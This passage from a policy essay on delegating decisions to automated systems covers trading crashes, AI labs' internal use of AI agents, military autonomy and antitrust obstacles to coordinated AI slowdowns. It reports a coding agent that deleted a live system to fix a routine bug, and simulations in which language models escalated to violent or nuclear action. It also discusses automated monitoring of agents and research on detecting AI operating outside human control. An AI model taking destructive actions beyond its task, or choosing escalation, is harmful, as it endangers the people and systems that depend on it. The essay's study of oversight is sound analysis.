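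Share indices that had already lost over 4% that day fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

As far as anyone knows, no program disobeyed its owner. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. The loss-of-control reading fits those few minutes well, because the market had moved beyond any limits people would have set for it and no single trader could bring it back. An exchange couldn't do much alone either. The New York Stock Exchange switched some stocks to slower, partly manual trading, but other exchanges kept trading them. In the futures market, the Chicago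 exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

Even a single firm can fail to stop its own program. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the machines where it was working properly, which made the losses worse. Knight was free to stop trading, but it didn't understand the fault in time.

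### How much control the circuit breakers restored

Within five weeks of the flash crash, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes on every American exchange if its price moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 a permanent system that blocks trades too far from a stock's recent average price began replacing this rule. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, which now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

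This is good evidence for the collective-action reading. No dealer could have stopped the market alone, but a regulator with authority over every exchange could, and it acted within weeks. However, people regained control only over how far prices can move before trading stops. They did not end the speed race or bring back human dealers. Trading halts also have to take effect faster than people can decide, so people delegated those to machines too.

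Rules written in advance can misfire. On 24 August 2015, the new price limits caused 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds, and traders had trouble pricing funds whose holdings had stopped trading. Exchanges and regulators then adjusted the rules. This roughly matches Chin and colleagues' account of how delegation should work, in which people give up control of single trades but keep control of a higher-level goal. But exchanges and regulators acted only after a visible crash. Regulators could also reconstruct that crash second by second because exchanges record every order.

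### How much of their own work AI laboratories delegate

AI companies are delegating the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". It later began to publish figures, and its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

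Yang's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. The rating scale comes from the research institute Epoch AI, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. More than 90% of the work was rated at least collaborative, and none was rated fully autonomous.

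*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Screening on that scale has to be automatic, because reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would have taken about 17,000 people working full time that month. The blocking rate doesn't show how many bad decisions got through.

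Anthropic says Claude also writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That figure doesn't measure how carefully engineers check the code before the company uses it.

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 look more reassuring. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from that month, reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% could include anything from three short messages to a complete rewrite by an engineer. DeepMind counted merge requests while Anthropic rated kinds of work, so the two figures can't show which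 company has delegated more.

AI may be moving from carrying out decisions to making them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

All of this is delegation in the full sense, and the companies chose it deliberately. So far, it fits well with the view that delegating to AI is an exercise of human control. Engineers want more research done, AI does it, and both companies say people still direct most of it.

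### Wanting to slow down together

The leaders of these companies are less content with the industry's speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

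Coinlive reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had already told *TIME* that promising to halt training alone is meaningless if competitors carry on. A company that reasons this way would want its rivals to slow down, and would slow down itself if they did. If the reasoning is sincere, the laboratories are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and reliable promises could be enough to get them to hold back.

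The laboratories had not agreed on a common limit by early December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was still discussing what to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this measure misses the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a laboratory could respect such a limit and still make its models much better at AI research. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was split over a coordinated slowdown, and antitrust law makes even discussing one risky.

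Meanwhile, development at Anthropic was accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that help from AI was responsible. It also found no bottleneck likely to hold back progress.

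METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also stopped collecting data about six weeks after Amodei's essay, too soon to tell whether he meant it. The other laboratories have given mixed accounts of their own speed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration from AI, but in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

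Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slower one, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. Unlike the tenth lender, which had to drop its reviewers or close, Anthropic could probably have slowed down and survived, so by Olsaretti's definition it was delegating voluntarily. Kaplan thought, however, that slowing down alone would not have done any good.

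### Safety pledges under competition

Several AI companies once promised to stop unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some of them now made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts. The highest grade in the index was Anthropic's C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reports that Anthropic also removed its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI.

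A conditional pledge can be as good as an unconditional one. The four lenders that could gain by keeping their reviewers kept cooperating only because each would stop if another did. "We will pause if our rivals pause" could work the same way, provided the companies can see what their rivals are doing and one of them is willing to pause first. Unless both conditions are met, four companies can each keep a conditional promise for years without ever pausing.

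It is harder to establish that competition caused the retreat. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies, examined a broader set of commitments in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and found that companies tend not to keep them when they conflict with releasing a model. That fits the competitive explanation, and so do the new conditions about rivals. But a company might also abandon a pledge because it wants the revenue, or because it wrote the pledge badly when it knew less about its own technology. Watchdogs are also more likely to notice broken commitments than kept ones.

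At least one commitment survived heavy pressure. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks only hours later. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Anthropic's control extended only to the military's use of Anthropic models, not to its use of AI in general.

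### Speed and human judgement in armed forces

The main argument for military delegation is speed. Suppose a missile travelling at one kilometre a second appears on a ship's radar 30 kilometres away, giving the crew 30 seconds to stop it. If an officer needs 20 seconds to study the screen and decide, only ten remain to hit the missile, and several missiles at once might leave no time. A navy that requires an officer to approve every shot could lose ships to one that doesn't.

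The same reasoning now extends to planning and command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI organises and analyses the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The plans also cover nuclear command and communications. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment.

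Jamming, as well as speed, pushes armed forces to delegate to AI. In Ukraine, it cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that drones that can guide themselves hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones that depend on a pilot throughout. A person can still choose the target while the drone flies the last stretch alone. An army under attack would waste most of its drones if it refused to let them guide themselves, so it has a stronger case than any AI laboratory for saying it has no acceptable alternative.

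Published policy keeps people involved in the use of force, but the requirements for autonomous weapons are loose. The American directive on these weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review because attacks may come very quickly. The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

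Outsiders know much less about practice. NATO bought an AI-assisted command system, Maven Smart System, in 2025. Fujimoto and Benz note that US government auditors told the Defense Department that year to develop a way to measure the progress of its command programme. Neither fact shows how long officers spend reviewing the software's recommendations. The best-known account of that is an April 2024 report in the magazine *+972*, which said Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. If the report is right, those officers approved decisions without influencing them much, like the credit officer who sees only the applications that a model has already recommended.

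Delegation could also leave both sides less safe. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, has warned of a "flash war", in which two automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene. He based the term on the flash crash, but pointed out that a war has no referee to halt it. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Those models are now old and the crises were invented, but later tests on 12 newer models gave similar results.

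One state can keep officers in charge of its own weapons, as the United States has promised to do for nuclear ones, and in peacetime the risk is usually acceptable. For all states to do so together, each would have to verify what the others were doing. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. They know of no comparable test for AI. A missile battery that needs an officer's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. If the states are in an assurance game too, better inspection could solve the problem. Without it, a shared wish to stop is harder to act on in the military case than in the other two.

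### What adoption figures and stated pressure can prove

Adoption figures measure how much people use AI, not whether they have lost control of it. A laboratory where AI writes 90% of the code may direct its research better than before, or may hardly understand that research. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how often engineers reject the AI's work for good reasons, and how well the laboratory works when it switches the agents off for a week.

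In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to detect AI systems operating outside human control and interviewed 14 experts. In June 2026 the researchers knew of no confirmed real-world case on which to test their methods. They found that people check AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. They recommend watching how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. A slow decline in checking could go unnoticed for years, unlike a sudden failure. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and deleted the live system to rebuild it. People noticed the resulting 13-hour outage within hours.

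Claims of competitive pressure are also weak evidence, because "our rivals would do it anyway" is a convenient thing to say. A useful test is whether the speaker asks for a rule that would bind them too, as the Staffordshire potters did. Amodei partly passes this test. Amodei (2026) insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI and those who govern it. According to Huxiu, he asked Congress to impose a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a newly trained model to develop the next one. That would restrict the same delegation that Anthropic measures. But Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and a company in the lead may gain from a rule that slows everyone down, so asking for such a rule doesn't prove sincerity.

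| Question | Finance | AI laboratories | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose? | Trading firms and exchanges | Company leaders | Governments and commanders |
| Under what pressure? | Slow dealers lose money to fast ones | Fear of falling behind, though not always of failing | Fear of defeat, short warning times and jamming |
| Could one party reverse it? | Investors could, but dealers only at a loss | Probably, at the cost of its position in the race | Often in peacetime, but at great risk in battle |
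| Could all together? | Yes, through a regulator with power over every exchange | Probably, if they could agree on what to limit and check it | In principle, but no one yet knows how to verify it |
| Did they? | They added trading halts but kept the speed race | They endorsed a slower pace but had set no common limit by early December 2026 | The US and China made a joint statement on nuclear weapons, without inspections |
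| Which reading fits best? | Collective action, with a brief loss of control in 2010 | Exercise of control within each company, collective action over the pace | Collective action, with the weakest joint ability of the three |

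## What each answer implies for law and policy

A banking regulator worried about the ten lenders could charge them for dropping their reviewers, which suits the collective-action reading. It could instead order them to keep people who can judge a loan, which suits the loss-of-control reading, or let them drop the reviewers but hold them liable for the damage if loans go bad, which suits the exercise-of-control reading.

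On the original figures, the choice between the two answers makes little difference to policy, because either an order to keep reviewers or any charge above $2 million for dropping them would bring them back. The choice matters more when delegation leaves the lenders better off overall. Suppose better models cut the harm from one lender's decision from $10 million to $2 million, while the saving stays at $3 million. If all ten lenders drop their reviewers, each ends up $1 million better off. A tax equal to the harm done to rivals would be $1.8 million, and every lender would pay it and still drop its reviewers. On the collective-action reading, no problem remains. On the loss-of-control reading, one does, because the market is still losing the people who could take over its decisions again.

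### Three lists of remedies

Remedies for a collective-action problem change what each party gains by holding back, or make its promise to hold back believable. They include common standards, treaties with inspections, and taxes such as the one in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham 2026) quotes Anna Tavis of New York University, who thinks employers that buy AI face a prisoner's dilemma. She argues that holding back alone is "basically surrender" because only government can regulate all employers at once. But Klarna brought human agents back on its own and stayed in business, so her claim is too strong for some employers.

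Remedies for a loss of control preserve people's ability to control what happens. A law could require lenders to keep trained staff, as nuclear plants must, and to maintain a fallback that works without AI. It could also forbid delegating certain decisions to AI, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets.

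Such a reserve can be cheap. Suppose $300,000 a year keeps one team of former reviewers in practice without employing it full time. Restoring full review would take seven teams, so the ten lenders could keep that ability for $210,000 each a year, out of a gain of $1 million. But each lender would prefer the other nine to pay, so preserving control is itself a collective-action problem and probably requires a levy or a law.

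If delegating to AI is an exercise of human control, ordinary liability and competition are enough. On liability, Tavis warns employers that blaming the vendor is "not going to work". On competition, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This can work for practices that recruits and customers notice and care about. It is less likely to protect a lender's checks against a rare crash, because borrowers don't see those checks and other lenders get most of the benefit.

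| Measure | Collective action | Loss of control | Exercise of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for dropping reviewers | For, if the harm to others is large | For, if enough reviewers stay | Against, beyond paying for harm |
| Seven teams kept in practice | For, if a crash would cost more | For | Against |
| Regular days without the model | For, as proof that rivals kept staff | For, as practice | For, if insurers ask for them |
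| Liability for a crash | For, if lenders can pay | Not enough alone | For |
| Ban on agreements between lenders | Against, for safety agreements | Depends on who would gain power | For |

Regular drills in which lenders work for a day without the model make sense under all three readings. They would keep reviewers in practice, let each lender see whether its rivals still have reviewers, and help insurers decide how much to charge.

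Other remedies conflict with each other. If a common standard leads all ten lenders to buy the same approved model, the lenders become easier to inspect but more likely to fail together. The sharpest conflict is over agreements between competitors. These are the obvious way to stop a race to delegate, but competition law exists to prevent them.

### Measuring human influence

A law that protects people's ability to steer society needs a way to tell whether they are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but one of their main proposals is to measure it. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely read or watched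 material is produced by AI. For the state, they would look at AI's role in courts, policy and security, and at whether voting still changes policy.

They also give two possible baselines. When they wrote, workers' share of American output had stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending was about 70% of output. The two figures are more informative together. If labour's share fell to 30% while benefits kept consumer spending at 70%, people could still influence what firms produced by choosing what to buy. But they would depend on the state for the money and could no longer put pressure on anyone by striking.

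Counting decisions can give a misleading picture of who is in control. A lender's model might decide five million applications a year while the board makes ten decisions about how the model should behave. AI then makes almost all the decisions, but the board may still be firmly in charge. Someone has to judge which decisions matter, and the firms that know most about this also have a reason to make the figure look good.

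Regulators also need to decide in advance what they will do when a measure reaches a given level. Nobody would notice the loss of the fourth review team, so a regulator who waited for a visible sign would act too late. A rule that funded training once only eight teams remained would leave one team to spare while new reviewers learned the job.

### Why competition law can block a safety agreement

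The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

If the ten lenders agreed to keep their reviewers, each would forgo $3 million in savings, and none could offer the cheaper, faster loans that some borrowers want. Such an agreement among competitors would look a lot like a cartel. The lenders would answer that review prevents a crash, but slow lenders trying to protect themselves from a faster competitor would say the same.

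Past cases give regulators reason to suspect agreements between competitors to hold back. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Breaking these agreements would have given people cleaner air, whereas a lender that stops holding back makes a crash more likely. Since competitors agree to hold back in both cases, a court has to work out whether a particular agreement harms the public or protects it.

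American courts are also wary of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this race-to-the-bottom argument in 1978, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that anyone who thought it dangerous should take that up with Congress.

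### The dispute over slowing down together

This law became an issue for the AI companies in September 2026, when Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging".

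He therefore wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting. The two men may have had different work in mind. Companies can probably share methods for testing models without much legal risk. Only a promise to improve their models more slowly would end the race, and that carries far more legal risk.

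On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior laboratory employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs offer this as a sign of early coordination, but it is at least as good a sign that the laboratories face a collective action problem that only coordination can solve.

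The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to a private agreement. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears a loss of control over AI, which he said will "quickly spin out of human control" if self-serving deals between powerful companies determine how safe it is.

The suit looks weak on its facts. Praising an essay does not amount to a promise to carry it out, and the laboratories still had no common limit in early December. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, which makes it hard to argue that its subscribers have received less. But even a weak suit can discourage an agreement, because a company's lawyers have to consider how later plaintiffs could use a signed one.

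### What the antitrust experts would allow

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber, a business lobby, gives no count, so the answers are more useful as a source of arguments than as a poll.

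One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it dangerous for agencies to weigh lost competition against safety at all, because the engineers' case may forbid it, the agencies lack the expertise, and advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment. A third doubted that the major developers have the right incentives and preferred regulation in advance, which binds everyone without requiring competitors to agree.

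Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The obvious place for new guidance is the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were revising them.

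Guidance could settle the easier half of the problem by reassuring companies that want to compare test results or report incidents to each other. But a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so it would not stop four subscribers from suing. Laboratories that wanted to agree on a speed limit would need an exemption from Congress, or a law that set the limit for them.

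Neither looked likely in the autumn of 2026. Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep newcomers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of the industry agreed, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

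The suspicion is reasonable, because a speed limit hurts the leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up. The companies can partly address it by asking for a law that someone else enforces. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing. The speed limits belong on the loss-of-control list because they restrict what people may delegate, while pacing by law is a collective-action remedy. The engineers' case and the plaintiffs leave this option open, but it depends on a government that wants to legislate.

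The White House preferred to seek promises from AI companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord asks companies to accept four layers of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level oversight, and that its terms amounted to companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Outside evaluators could make a later agreement easier to verify, but the accord doesn't remove any company's reason to race.

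### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a wider attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

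The declaration draws on all three lists. Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, and policymakers recognised the need for clear rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage.

The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. In an assurance game, a pledge can be useful even without enforcement, because comparable tests and incident reports would show companies whether their rivals are being careful. But the signatories most need this information about Google, Meta and the Chinese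 laboratories, which made no pledge. Unlike the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, the Paris Call does not penalize outsiders.

The shutdown promise also covers only part of what it takes to reverse a decision. If a developer switched off the model a lender relies on, the lender would still need people who could judge loans, and the declaration contains no commitment to keep them.

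### The danger of a strong coordinator

The surest way to make rivals hold back is to give one body power over all of them. This remedy conflicts with the loss-of-control reading if people lose their influence to that body. Companies would also have good reason to try to influence a body that decided how fast every laboratory may move. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in his company's dominance.

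A legislature can divide the power by setting the limit itself, having a separate agency check compliance, letting companies appeal to a court, and making the arrangement expire after three years unless legislators renew it. Each safeguard makes abuse harder but slows the response. A regulator who can order human review at ten lenders in a day might need a year if two other bodies had to approve the order, and house prices could fall in the meantime.

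One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily withdraw guidance that is no longer useful. That protects people from a bad rule, but it also makes the rule less effective at ending a race. A laboratory that slows down because its rivals must do the same takes a large risk if the next president can quickly lift the limit.
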